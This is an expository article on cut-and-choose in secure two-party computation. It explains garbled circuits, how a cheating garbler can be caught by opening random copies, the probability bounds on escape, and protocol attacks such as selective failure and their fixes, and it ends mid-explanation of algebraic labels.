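# Cut-and-choose: catching a cheating party by opening randomly chosen copies

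## How a garbled circuit can be faked and how random opening exposes it

Cut-and-choose is a method for checking secret objects when the party that made them may be cheating. The maker produces many copies of the object and commits to them, so that no copy can change afterwards. The checker picks some copies at random, the maker opens them, and the checker inspects them. If every opened copy is sound, the two parties use the unopened ones. Cryptographers apply the method mainly in secure two-party computation, where two parties who distrust each other compute a result from private data. The objects they check are garbled circuits, a kind of encrypted program that runs once.

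The name "cut-and-choose" comes from dividing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses a half, so nobody needs a judge. *The Value of Self-Enforcing Protocols* (Schneier, 2009) uses it as the everyday example of a procedure designed so that neither side can cheat. In the cryptographic method, one party likewise makes the copies and the other then chooses among them. However, the checker inspects the chosen copies and discards them instead of keeping them like the chosen piece of cake. A cheating maker can also escape detection by luck, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

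### Two parties and one function

Suppose a buyer will pay at most x and a seller will accept no less than y. Before negotiating, they want to know whether x is at least as large as y, but neither wants to reveal their number to the other. In general, two parties hold private inputs x and y and want to learn f(x, y) for a function f they have agreed on.

Cryptographers judge a protocol against an imaginary arrangement in which both parties privately give their numbers to a third person they trust completely, who announces the answer. *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, the 2007 paper by Lindell and Pinkas behind much of what follows, defines a protocol as secure if a cheating party can do no more harm in it than in that arrangement. A party can still refuse to take part, enter a false price, or leave early, perhaps already knowing the answer. A secure protocol can also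 reveal whatever can be worked out from the answer itself.

The difficulty of the task depends on what the parties may do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives to try to learn more than it should. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) think that the semi-honest model assumes weaker opponents than are realistic in most situations. It fits some cases, such as partners who trust each other today but worry that someone will break into the stored records later.

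### One garbled AND gate

The standard protocol for semi-honest parties goes back to Andrew Yao in 1986. The parties first write f as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. One party, the garbler, encrypts the circuit, and the other, the evaluator, runs the encrypted version.

A single AND gate is enough to see how this works. Input wire a carries the garbler's bit, input wire b carries the evaluator's bit, and the output wire is c.

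1. The garbler chooses two random strings for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one to stand for 1. These are the wire labels: A0 and A1, B0 and B1, C0 and C1. A typical length is 128 bits.
2. For each of the four possible input pairs, the garbler encrypts the correct output label under the two input labels. The row for a = 1 and b = 0, for instance, contains C0, and only someone who holds both A1 and B0 can decrypt it.
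3. The garbler shuffles the four rows and sends them, along with the label for its own bit. If that bit is 1 the evaluator receives A1, which to the evaluator is just a random string.
4. The evaluator obtains the label for its own bit b, by a route explained below.
5. Holding one label for each input wire, the evaluator decrypts one row and finds one output label.

In step 4, the evaluator cannot ask for B0 or B1 directly, because the request would reveal b. The garbler cannot send both, because the evaluator could then open two rows and learn the gate's output for both values of b. Oblivious transfer, a protocol between a sender with two strings and a receiver with a choice bit, solves this problem. The receiver gets the string it chose and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which string the receiver chose. Here the garbler inputs B0 and B1, the evaluator inputs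 b, and the evaluator receives only the label for b.

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek encrypt each row with a hash function H, a public function whose outputs look random. The row for labels A and B in gate number i is H(A, B, i) XOR C, where XOR combines two strings bit by bit. Anyone who knows A and B can recompute the hash and remove it to recover C. Each label also carries a random bit that points to the right row, so the evaluator does not have to try all four.

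In a full circuit, the label C becomes an input label of the next gate, and the evaluator works through thousands or millions of gates this way without learning what any label stands for. The garbler supplies a decoding table that translates labels back into bits only for the final output wires. The evaluator can then report the answer to the garbler. The garbler's input stays private because the evaluator never holds both labels of the same wire.

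### Why a false gate looks like a true one

Everything above assumes that the garbler encrypted the gate the parties agreed on. A malicious garbler can encrypt a different one. The table shows the four rows, before shuffling, for an honest AND gate and for an OR gate put in its place.

| a | b | Labels needed | Content in an AND gate | Content in an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0, B0 | C0 | C0 |
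| 0 | 1 | A0, B1 | C0 | C1 |
| 1 | 0 | A1, B0 | C0 | C1 |
| 1 | 1 | A1, B1 | C1 | C1 |

The evaluator sees only four random-looking strings of equal length, not these columns. It decrypts one string and gets another random-looking string. To notice that C1 appears three times, it would need to decrypt several rows, but it has the labels for only one.

An honest AND gate becomes an OR gate if we swap the meanings of the two labels on all three wires, so that A0 stands for 1 and A1 for 0, and likewise for B and C. The output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. The same four encrypted rows can therefore be either gate, depending on what the labels mean, and nobody can tell from the rows alone which one the garbler intended.

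In a circuit of one gate, the evaluator might still catch the fraud from the output, since an AND gate can never output 1 when b = 0. For a gate deep inside a large circuit, the evaluator has no decoding table and no such clue. The encryption that protects an honest garbler's input also hides a dishonest garbler's change to the gate. Lindell (2015) states in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* that the evaluator cannot detect a garbling of a different function, because of the garbling.

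Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek note that a false circuit may leak the evaluator's entire input. In the price example, the buyer, who garbles the circuit, could send one that ignores x and outputs the first bit of y. The seller would mistake the result for the answer to the agreed question and report it back.

### The basic protocol

Cut-and-choose lets the evaluator inspect some circuits without looking inside the ones it will use. It also requires a commitment, which is a message that fixes a value without showing it. A commitment must be hiding, so that the receiver learns nothing about the value before the sender opens it, and binding, so that the sender cannot open it to a different value. In a simple version, the sender publishes a hash of the value combined with a random string, and later reveals the value and the string.

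The following outline of Lindell and Pinkas's protocol omits the mechanisms that make each party use the same input in every copy.

1. The parties agree on a circuit for f and on a number of copies n.
2. The garbler builds n garbled circuits, each with fresh random labels, and prepares commitments to both labels of every input wire in every copy.
3. For each bit of y, the evaluator fetches the matching labels for all n copies in a single oblivious transfer.
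4. The garbler sends the n garbled circuits and all the commitments.
5. The parties draw a random string of n bits. A 1 makes the copy at that position a check copy, and a 0 makes it an evaluation copy.
6. The garbler opens the commitments that belong to the check copies. The evaluator decrypts every row of every gate in them and compares the result with the agreed circuit. If a single gate is wrong, the evaluator stops.
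7. In the evaluation copies the garbler opens only the labels that stand for x. The evaluator runs these copies and accepts the output that most of them give.

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek also describe a way to open copies that requires less communication. The garbler derives all the randomness in a copy from one short seed and at first sends only a hash of the circuit. To open the copy, the garbler reveals the seed, and the evaluator rebuilds the circuit and checks that its hash matches. Each check copy therefore requires sending very little data.

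The method depends on the order of steps 4 and 5. The copies must be fixed before the draw, because a garbler who knew the draw in advance would build the check copies honestly and falsify the rest, and the inspection would find nothing. The garbler must also commit to the labels, with each label tied to the bit it stands for, because fixing the encrypted gates alone would still allow cheating. Lindell and Pinkas warn of a circuit with two sets of keys, one that opens it correctly and one that does not. Without the commitments, the garbler could supply the good set if the copy is checked and the bad set if it is used.

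In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol, the parties toss coins jointly to choose which circuits to open. The evaluator commits to a random string, the garbler commits to another, both open their commitments, and the XOR of the two strings determines the choice. Letting the evaluator choose alone would be enough against a cheating garbler, but the security proof needs the joint toss for the case where the evaluator cheats.

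An opened copy can't be used to compute the answer, because opening reveals both labels of every wire. If the garbler then sent the label for one of its own input bits in that copy, the evaluator could look it up and read the bit. The evaluator could also run the copy on any y it liked, as often as it liked, and collect answers it has no right to. The evaluator therefore never has direct evidence about the circuits that produce its answer. It infers that they are sound from the opened circuits, which came from the same garbler and were chosen at random.

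Lecture slides for Brown University's *CSCI 1515 Applied Cryptography* describe two versions of cut-and-choose that differ in how many copies the evaluator opens. In the simpler version, the evaluator opens all but one of the n copies and runs the remaining one. A garbler who falsifies a single copy escapes detection with probability 1/n, so reducing that chance to one in a trillion would take a trillion circuits. In the other version, the evaluator opens half the copies, runs the rest and takes the majority output. To cheat, the garbler must get many false copies past the check, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of copies.

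### What a level of 2^-40 means

Cryptographers state such a guarantee as a statistical security level s, meaning that cheating succeeds undetected with probability at most 2^-s. A common choice is s = 40, which limits that probability to about one in 1.1 trillion. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek give 40 or 80 as typical values.

The number 40 can be much smaller than the usual 128 or 256 bits of an encryption key because it sets the garbler's chance of cheating successfully, while key length sets how many possible keys an attacker faces. Someone who has recorded an encrypted message can attack it at home for years. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying all 2^40 keys of a 40-bit cipher takes about a microsecond, while trying 2^128 keys would take some ten trillion years. A garbler who sends false circuits gets only one draw, in which the evaluator takes part, and a faster computer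 does not improve the odds. A failed attempt also exposes the garbler. Even if the evaluator allowed a million attempts, the total risk would be only about one in a million.

The strength of a 128-bit key also depends on the belief that nobody has a method much better than guessing, which a mathematical discovery could overturn. A statistical bound comes from counting the possible draws, so it doesn't depend on such a belief. To preserve this advantage, Lindell and Pinkas put the evaluator's share of the coin toss in a perfectly hiding commitment and the garbler's labels in perfectly binding ones. Even unlimited computing power would then not help the garbler foresee the draw or alter a copy after it. With the simple hash commitment, this guarantee would depend on the security of the hash function.

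A complete protocol needs both kinds of protection because the garbled gates are encryptions. Its total failure probability is at most 2^-s plus a term for the chance of breaking the cryptography. Designers make that term negligible by choosing long enough keys.

### Origins

Cut-and-choose is older than its use on garbled circuits. Crépeau's *Cut-and-choose protocol* (2005) in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security traces the first instance to Michael Rabin in 1977. Rabin used it to convince one party that a number supplied by the other was the product of two primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4. In 1983, David Chaum used it to support blind signatures, where the signer does not see the message it signs.

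There was already another remedy for garbled circuits. In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how a party can attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message, which proves that the message follows the protocol without revealing anything else. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, still describe the overhead of this method as high.

Cut-and-choose was the more efficient alternative, but for years it was folklore that nobody had proved secure. In 2006 Mohassel and Franklin, and separately Kiraz and Schoenmakers, published versions without full security proofs. Lindell and Pinkas published the first complete proof a year later. They found the folklore description too vague to implement safely. For example, it didn't specify what the evaluator should do when the evaluation copies disagree. Disagreement shows that the garbler cheated, so the natural response is to stop, but stopping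 lets the garbler learn a bit of y.

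## How often a cheating garbler escapes in a single computation

Stopping when the evaluation copies disagree leaks information, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing an output anyway. The older rule is to take the majority output. Later protocols can recover the right answer as long as at least one evaluation copy is good. The rule determines how many copies a cheating garbler has to falsify, and counting the ways to choose which copies to open then gives the garbler's chance of escape.

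### Counting the draws

Suppose the garbler makes n copies and b of them are bad. A copy is bad if it computes something other than f, or if the garbler supplied wrong labels for the evaluator's input to that copy. The evaluator opens k copies at random and evaluates the remaining e = n − k.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The evaluator has C(n, k) equally likely ways to choose its check copies, and C(n − b, k) of them consist only of good copies. The garbler therefore passes the inspection with probability

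C(n − b, k) / C(n, k).

The escape probability is also a product of b fractions, e/n × (e − 1)/(n − 1) × (e − 2)/(n − 2) and so on, one for each bad copy that has to stay unopened. Each additional bad copy multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, so a sensible cheater falsifies as few copies as the output rule allows.

If the evaluator opens all but one of the n copies, the garbler needs only one bad copy to cheat and, by the formula, escapes detection with probability 1/n. With two bad copies, the garbler would always be caught, because the evaluator would open at least one of them.

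Opening half the copies works much better. The table shows the outcomes when the evaluator opens five of ten copies, which it can choose in 252 ways.

| Bad copies | Draws that miss all of them | Chance of passing the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 50% |
| 2 | 56 | 22% |
| 3 | 21 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

A garbler can pass the inspection without changing the result. A single bad copy escapes inspection half the time, but the other four evaluation copies are good, so the majority output is still correct. To change the majority output, the garbler needs three bad copies among the five evaluated, and succeeds with probability 21/252, or 1 in 12. If one good evaluation copy is enough to give the right answer, all five must be bad, and the probability is 1/252.

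### Majority output

Opening more copies makes the evaluator more likely to find any given bad one. It also leaves fewer copies to evaluate, so the garbler needs fewer bad ones to form a majority. With ten copies, opening seven leaves three to evaluate, and the garbler needs two of those to be bad. The garbler then escapes with probability 8/120, or 1 in 15, which is better for the evaluator than the 1 in 12 above. Opening nine is worse for the evaluator than either, at 1 in 10.

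Most early protocols opened half of the copies. For large n, the evaluator then runs n/2 copies, and the garbler needs at least n/4 bad ones, since an even split is enough to leave the right answer without a majority. With k = n/2 and b = n/4, the formula becomes C(3n/4, n/2) / C(n, n/2). By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the numerator grows roughly like 2^(0.689n) and the denominator like 2^n. This gives the error of 2^(-0.311n) that Lindell and Pinkas prove for their protocol in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*. Each additional copy multiplies the garbler's chance by about 0.81, and 128 copies reduce it to about 2^-40.

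For their 2007 protocol, the same two authors had proved an error bound of only 2^(-n/17), which required 680 copies to reach the same level of 2^(-40). A team that implemented the protocol in 2009 conjectured that its true error was 2^(-n/4) and ran it with 160 copies. The garbler's actual chance of escaping can be lower than the proven bound, so a loose bound can make honest parties garble hundreds of circuits they may not need.

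In *Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries*, shelat and Shen proved that opening about 60% of the copies is best, rather than half. For any number e of opened copies, the garbler's best plan is to falsify just enough copies to form a majority of those left unopened, because falsifying more would only raise the risk of exposure. The escape probability then depends on e alone, and they find its minimum by comparing the probabilities for neighbouring values of e.

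Take an even number of evaluation copies, e = 2m. Going from 2m to 2m + 2 of them multiplies the garbler's chance by

(2m + 1)(2m + 2) / (m(n − m − 1)).

Evaluating more copies and checking fewer helps the evaluator while this ratio is below 1 and hurts once it is above 1. For large n the ratio is close to 4m/(n − m), which equals 1 when m = n/5. The evaluator should therefore evaluate about two fifths of the copies and check the other three fifths. Odd values of e lead to the same proportion.

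The error at this optimum is 2^(-0.32n), or very nearly (4/5)^n, so each extra copy cuts the garbler's remaining chance of escaping by about a fifth. For an error of 2^-40, the bound requires 125 copies instead of 128. This saving is tiny, and the result is useful mostly because it shows that an evaluator who opens a fixed share of the copies and takes the majority output of the rest can't do noticeably better by opening a different share.

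An exact count, without the approximation, lowers the number of copies slightly further. Brandão (2013), in *Secure Two-Party Computation with Reusable Bit-Commitments*, puts the minimum at 123, of which the evaluator opens 74 and runs 49. To escape, the garbler would have to falsify 25 copies and have them all land among the 49. Each copy contributes only about 0.322 bits of statistical security, so using far fewer copies required a different output rule.

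### When one good copy is enough

In 2013 Lindell, Brandão, and the team of Huang, Katz and Evans independently published protocols in which one good evaluation copy is enough for the evaluator to get the right answer. In Lindell's and Brandão's protocols, if the copies disagree, the evaluator learns the garbler's input and can use it to compute f itself.

Under majority output, the garbler needs every bad copy to stay unopened, but good copies may be either opened or evaluated. Under the new rule, the fraud also fails if any good copy is evaluated. The garbler therefore has to guess exactly which copies will be opened, making those good and all the others bad.

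A cheating garbler's chance of guessing how the evaluator will split the n copies into opened and evaluated ones depends on the number of possible splits. If the evaluator always evaluates e copies, there are C(n, e) possible splits, and the garbler guesses the right one with probability 1/C(n, e). If the evaluator tosses a fair coin for each copy, there are 2^n splits, because the number of opened copies can also vary. With ten copies, the coin tosses lower the garbler's chance to 1 in 1,024, from 1 in 252 when the evaluator always evaluates five.

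At the usual security level, a fixed split needs only a few more circuits than a variable one. Forty copies with exactly half opened give an error of about 2^-37. The conference slides *Communication complexity of the forge-and-lose technique* (Brandão, 2013) list 44 copies for a fixed split and 40 for a variable one. Choosing by coin tosses could open every copy, leaving none to evaluate. If the evaluator excludes that outcome, the error for n copies is exactly 1/(2^n − 1), according to *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*.

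With n copies and at least one of them evaluated, no method of choosing which copies to open can push the error below 2^-n. The garbler can toss a fair coin for each copy and falsify the copy on heads. However the evaluator splits the copies into opened and evaluated ones, the tosses match that split with probability 2^-n. The evaluator therefore can't do better than choosing with fair coins if only the number of copies matters.

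Some applications can accept a much weaker guarantee. A company that would lose its customers if exposed may not cheat if it expects to be caught 99 times out of 100. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Lindell calculates that a 99% chance of detection takes 24 copies when half are opened and the majority output is used, and 8 copies under the one-good-copy rule. Under that rule, 11 copies raise the chance to 99.9%.

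### When checking costs less than evaluating

All these results minimise the number of copies, which makes sense if every copy requires the same resources. In practice, a check copy and an evaluation copy can require very different amounts, and which requires more depends on which resource is measured.

Lindell compares the two rules by counting encryptions. The garbler computes four per gate for every copy. The evaluator computes four more per gate for a check copy, because it has to verify all four rows, but only one for an evaluation copy. A check copy therefore takes eight encryptions per gate and an evaluation copy takes five. Opening half of 128 copies takes 832 encryptions per gate in total, while opening 60% of 125 copies takes 850, about 2% more, even though it uses fewer circuits.

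Evaluating a copy, however, takes far more traffic than checking one. When the garbler derives each copy from a short seed, it sends only the seed and a hash for a check copy, but must send an evaluation copy in full. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) calculates r, the ratio of evaluation traffic to checking traffic, for several circuits. The circuit for one block of the encryption standard AES, a common test case, has about 6,800 gates that must be sent, at 256 bits each. A hash and a seed together take 384 bits, so r is 4,533. For a circuit that sorts a million 32-bit numbers, r is 4.2 billion.

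With ratios like these, making many more copies than necessary and evaluating very few reduces traffic. Brandão's slides compare two options under the one-good-copy rule. The first makes 41 copies and evaluates at most 20. The second makes 123 and evaluates at most 8, sending only seeds and hashes for the rest. Both reduce a cheating garbler's chance of escaping to 2^-40. The second does so because there are just over 2^40 ways to pick at most 8 copies out of 123. For AES, the second option reduces garbled-circuit traffic from 107 megabits to 21 and the protocol's other traffic from 54 to 34, so the total falls from 161 megabits to 55.

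Zhu and colleagues model this trade-off as a game between garbler and evaluator. The total number of copies, n, is public. The garbler picks b, the number of bad copies. The evaluator draws i, the number of copies it will evaluate, from a public probability distribution, where x_i is the probability of drawing i. The garbler knows the distribution but learns i only after committing to all its copies.

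If checking a copy costs 1 unit and evaluating it costs r, the evaluator's expected cost is

n + (r − 1) × (the sum of i · x_i over all i).

The evaluator wants to minimise this cost while keeping the garbler's chance below a limit ε, for example 2^-40, whatever b the garbler picks. Under majority output this means that for every b from 1 to n,

the sum of x_i · C(n − b, i − b) / C(n, i), taken over i from b to 2b (or to n if that is smaller), must be less than ε.

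The fraction is the probability that no bad copy is opened. The sum starts at i = b because with fewer evaluation copies than bad ones, at least one bad copy must be opened. It ends at i = 2b because beyond that the good copies form a majority. The x_i must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The quantity being minimized and the constraints are all linear in the unknown x_i, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly even for thousands of copies. Zhu and colleagues solve it for one value of n after another and keep the solution that makes this quantity smallest.

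The solutions almost never fix the number of evaluation copies. A garbler who knew that the evaluator would run exactly 23 copies would falsify exactly 12. If the evaluator sometimes runs 21, 12 bad copies are one more than the garbler needs in those cases, and the extra one raises its risk of being caught. If the garbler falsifies only 11, the good copies outvote them whenever the evaluator runs 23. When the number is hidden, every choice of b is wrong for some draws, which lets the evaluator do less work.

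The table gives the optimal strategies that Zhu and colleagues report for 2^-40, with the savings in traffic they calculate against earlier protocols.

| Output rule | Cost ratio r | Copies made | Copies evaluated, with probability | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 | 361 | 23 (72.2%), 21 (20.9%), 19 or fewer (6.9%) | 13.5% |
| Majority | 100 | 514 | 13 (94.7%), 11 (4.9%), other odd numbers up to 15 (0.4%) | 65.3% |
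| One good copy | 10 | 65 | 11 (80.3%), 10 (16.3%), 9 or fewer (3.4%) | 26.4% |
| One good copy | 100 | 180 | 7 (95.9%), 6 (4.0%), 5 or fewer (0.1%) | 57.0% |

Only odd numbers of evaluation copies appear under majority output. The garbler needs 6 bad copies out of 11, and still only 6 out of 12, since a tie is enough. The twelfth evaluation copy would add work and leave one more copy unopened, making it easier for bad copies to escape checking.

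Under the one-good-copy rule, the linear program is simple enough to solve by hand. A garbler who corrupts b copies wins only if the evaluator evaluates exactly those b copies. The constraint for each b is therefore x_b / C(n, b) < ε, so x_b can be at most about C(n, b)/2^40. Since evaluating fewer copies uses fewer resources, the evaluator gives 0, 1, 2 and so on as much probability as this limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

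With n = 65, there are about 179 billion ways to choose 10 copies, and dividing by 2^40 gives the 16.3% in the table. The probabilities of evaluating 10 or fewer copies add up to just under 20%. The remaining 80.3% is the probability of evaluating 11, which is slightly below the limit for 11. With 64 copies, the probabilities up to 11 would add up to less than 1, so the evaluator would sometimes have to evaluate 12. The strategy evaluates 10.8 copies on average and uses about 162 units at r = 10, compared with 220 for 40 copies with fair coin tosses.

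In these solutions, the evaluator opens every copy with probability just under 2^-40, and then has none left to run. Lindell's protocol excludes this outcome. Zhu and colleagues allow it, because a failure this rare stays within the error the parties have already accepted.

The savings grow with the cost ratio r. For majority output, Zhu and colleagues calculate that traffic falls by a factor of 6 to 16 when r is between 5,000 and a billion. For the one-good-copy rule, it falls by a factor of about 10 at r = 70 million, roughly the ratio for comparing two 1,000-character strings by edit distance. When only running time matters, they consider ratios of 8 to 128 typical, and running time under majority output falls by a factor of 1.45 to 3.

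Most of this gain comes from making many check copies, which take few resources, and only a little comes from randomising how many are checked. Under majority output with r between 1 and 100, randomised strategies improve on the best fixed number by between 1% and 11%. When r is above about 128, Zhu and colleagues use a fixed number because the linear programs take too long on a laptop and the optimal strategy hardly varies.

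Reducing the traffic also requires more computation. In the first row of the table, the garbler builds 361 circuits and the evaluator rebuilds well over 300 of them, so the plan suits machines with fast processors and a slow connection. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the ratio on the actual machines and network before choosing a strategy.

Hiding the number of check copies is easy in protocols where the garbler first commits to all copies and a joint coin toss then selects which to open. The parties agree on n and the probabilities in advance, and the toss also decides how many copies to open. Hiding the number is harder in Lindell and Pinkas's protocol with cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, where the evaluator selects its check copies during the transfer. That protocol's security proof relies on the garbler being able to verify that the evaluator opened exactly half. Protocols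 that send everything in one message need additional rounds, since the garbler must send the hashes before it knows which circuits to send in full.

The total n remains public in the 2016 game. *Cost-Aware Cut-and-Choose Games with Applications in Cryptography and Prefix-Free Codes* (Zhu and Huang, 2017) extends the game so that the evaluator also draws the number of challenges at random and hides it. A strategy can then give some probability to any number of challenges, however large, so the linear program has infinitely many variables and constraints. Zhu and Huang found a method of solving it whose time and memory grow only with the square of the largest number of challenges allowed. They also proved that this largest number is bounded for any fixed cost ratio, so their solution is optimal among all strategies, including those that allow more challenges.

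### What the bounds assume

Every formula above assumes that the evaluator recognises a bad copy whenever it opens one. This is safe to assume for whole garbled circuits, since the evaluator can verify every gate of an opened copy. Brandão lists this ability among the properties a garbling scheme must have for the method to work.

In some protocols, the evaluator can open a bad object without noticing the fault. Zhu and colleagues' formulas for batches of computations include the probability that it does notice, called the detection rate τ. This rate is 1 for most protocols, but 1/2 and 1/4 for two that check individual gates.

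A lower detection rate can greatly increase the garbler's chance of escaping, because it changes the garbler's best plan. Suppose that one good copy is enough, and that the evaluator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open each copy and notices a bad check copy only half the time. The garbler should then falsify every copy. Each one gets through if the evaluator leaves it closed, which has probability 1/2, or opens it and misses the fault, which has probability 1/4. With 40 copies, the garbler escapes with probability (3/4)^40, about 1 in 100,000, compared with 2^-40, about 1 in a trillion, under perfect detection. The evaluator would need 97 copies to bring the probability back down to 2^-40.

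That calculation still assumes that the evaluator misses faults independently in each copy. If the evaluator always misses a certain kind of fault, the garbler can put that fault in every copy, and checking more copies will not expose it.

The garbler must also be unable to predict the draw. Under the one-good-copy rule, the error equals the probability of the most likely split that leaves at least one copy to evaluate, so even a modest bias matters. If a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time assigns each of 40 copies, and the garbler knows the bias, the error rises from 2^-40 to about 2^-30. A joint coin toss prevents this because the result is uniform as long as one party tosses honestly. In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol with cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, the evaluator makes the choice alone, and the oblivious transfer hides it until the garbler has sent all the circuits.

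Finally, the formulas account only for bad circuits, not for the inputs the garbler uses in good ones. In their proof of the 60% rule, shelat and Shen assume that the garbler uses the same input in every evaluation copy. Without a mechanism to enforce this, a garbler could build all n circuits correctly, pass every check, and then supply the labels for a different x in each evaluation copy.

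## Attacks on the basic protocol and the proofs that answer them

Besides forging a majority of the evaluation copies, a garbler can try to learn the evaluator's input or make the evaluator compute with the wrong input. In several of these attacks, the garbler learns a secret from how the evaluator reacts to the cheating.

### Why the evaluator must not stop when copies disagree

Suppose the evaluator stops whenever its evaluation copies give different outputs. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* describes how a garbler can exploit this rule. The garbler builds one bad copy, which computes f if the evaluator's first input bit is 1 and outputs random garbage if it is 0. If the evaluator opens half the copies, the bad one stays closed half the time. When it stays closed, the evaluator stops if its first bit is 0 and finishes normally if it is 1, so the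 garbler learns the bit by seeing whether the evaluator stops. The garbler could learn any other yes-or-no fact about the evaluator's input y by changing what the bad copy computes.

The repair is for the evaluator to take the majority output and continue without revealing that the copies disagreed. Lindell calls this result absurd, because the evaluator knows that the garbler cheated but can't do anything about it. The evaluator must also keep the disagreement secret after the protocol ends. If the seller in the price example broke off negotiations because the copies disagreed, the buyer would still learn the bit. The evaluator can safely complain about a bad check copy, because neither the random choice of check copies nor their contents depend on y.

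### Labels that pass the check and fail in use

A garbler can also cheat with the labels for a correct circuit. Fairplay, a 2004 implementation of Yao's protocol, was vulnerable to this. Its garbler made m circuits and opened all but one, and the evaluator then fetched its labels for the remaining circuit by oblivious transfer. Mohassel and Franklin pointed out in *Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation* that the garbler could swap the two labels it entered into a transfer. The evaluator would receive a valid label for the opposite bit without noticing the swap. If the seller's minimum price is 12, or 1100 in binary, swapping the labels for the leading bit makes the circuit compute with 0100, which is 4.

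Their repair requires the garbler to commit to every label for the evaluator's input, together with the copy, wire and bit it belongs to, before the evaluator chooses which circuits to open. For check copies, the garbler opens these commitments. For evaluation copies, the oblivious transfer delivers each label with the information that opens its commitment, so the evaluator can detect a swapped label. The commitments also rule out circuits with two sets of keys.

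A garbler who builds every circuit correctly can still cheat by supplying a bad input label. For the evaluator's first input bit, it supplies the correct label for 1 and a random string for 0. An evaluator whose bit is 1 receives the correct label and never sees the random string. An evaluator whose bit is 0 cannot run any copy and has to stop. This is a selective-failure attack, meaning that the evaluator fails only for certain inputs, so the failure reveals the input. The garbler learns the bit every time, and opening more circuits doesn't help because they are all correct. Lindell and Pinkas showed that Mohassel and Franklin's protocol was open to this attack.

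Lindell and Pinkas prevent it by encoding the evaluator's input. The parties replace each of the evaluator's input bits with s new bits and add XOR gates to the circuit to recombine them. The evaluator picks random new bits whose XOR is the real bit. With s = 3, for example, it can encode 0 as 000, 011, 101 or 110.

If the garbler corrupts a label for one new bit, the evaluator fails with probability 1/2 whatever its real input is. Any s − 1 of the new bits are uniformly random, so corrupting labels for fewer than s of them reveals nothing about the real bit. The garbler's best attempt is to corrupt the label for 1 on all s new bits. If the real bit is 1, at least one new bit is 1 and the evaluator always fails. If the real bit is 0, the evaluator fails unless all the new bits are 0, which happens with probability 2^-(s−1). The two failure rates differ by 2^-(s−1), or about one in 550 billion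 for s = 40.

This encoding multiplies the number of oblivious transfers by s, so a 128-bit input needs 5,120 transfers when s = 40. The parties can reduce this number by using each new bit in the encoding of several real bits, but careless sharing makes the attack possible again. Suppose the first real bit is the XOR of new bits 1 to s, and the second is the XOR of new bits 2 to s + 1. The XOR of the two real bits is then the XOR of new bits 1 and s + 1. If the garbler corrupts the labels for 1 on those two wires and the evaluator doesn't stop, the garbler learns that both new bits are 0 and therefore that the two real bits are equal.

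Lindell and Pinkas proved that real bits can safely share new bits if the XOR of every group of real bits depends on at least s new bits. Defining each real bit as the XOR of a random subset of the new bits satisfies this condition with overwhelming probability. This takes four new bits per real bit once the input is longer than 2s bits, so the 128-bit input needs 512 transfers instead of 5,120.

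In 2011 Lindell and Pinkas found a simpler repair. The attack works because the evaluator checks the circuits separately from the transfers that deliver its labels. They combined the two steps in a cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, where the evaluator enters its input bits and its secret choice of check copies. For each of its input wires, the evaluator receives both labels in a check copy, but only the label for its own bit in an evaluation copy. The garbler enters its labels without knowing which copies the evaluator will check. The evaluator therefore catches or outvotes a copy with a corrupt label like any other bad copy, and doesn't need to encode its input. Authenticated garbling later removed selective failure in a different way.

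### Different inputs in different copies

Running many copies also lets a party use a different input in each. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of a circuit that computes the inner product of two bit strings, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. An evaluator who enters 100…0 in the first copy, 010…0 in the next and so on reads one bit of the garbler's input x from each output, and so learns all of x. A garbler who does the same learns less because it sees only the majority output. That output is still the majority value among the bits of the evaluator's input y, which the agreed function would never have revealed.

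The basic protocol holds the evaluator to one input because a single oblivious transfer per input bit covers all copies. It is harder to hold the garbler to one input because the garbler sends its own labels directly, and the evaluator must not learn which bits they stand for.

The 2007 protocol applies cut-and-choose a second time, to commitments. For each bit of its input, the garbler prepares many pairs of lists. One list contains commitments to the labels for 0 on that bit's wire in every copy, and the other contains commitments to the labels for 1. Each list starts with a commitment to the bit it stands for, and the garbler puts the two lists in random order. A second coin toss selects some of the pairs for inspection. In these, the garbler opens the leading bits and the labels for the check copies, and the evaluator compares them with the opened circuits. In each remaining pair, the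 garbler opens the labels for the evaluation copies from one list only. The evaluator can see that these labels all come from the same list, and so stand for the same bit, without learning which bit.

To use 0 in one copy and 1 in another, the garbler would need mixed lists in every pair the evaluator does not inspect. The evaluator catches the garbler by inspecting one of the mixed pairs and opening the copies involved. The number of commitments grows with the square of the number of copies. According to Lindell and Pinkas, an implementation with 160 copies and a 128-bit input had to compute and send 3,276,800 commitments.

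Their 2011 protocol replaces the lists with labels that have an algebraic structure. The parties agree on a number g in a mathematical group where nobody can efficiently recover an exponent from a power of g. For each bit of its input, the garbler picks two secret exponents, a0 for the value 0 and a1 for 1. For each copy j, it picks another secret exponent, rj. It derives the label for 0 in copy j from g^(a0·rj) and the label for 1 from g^(a1·rj).

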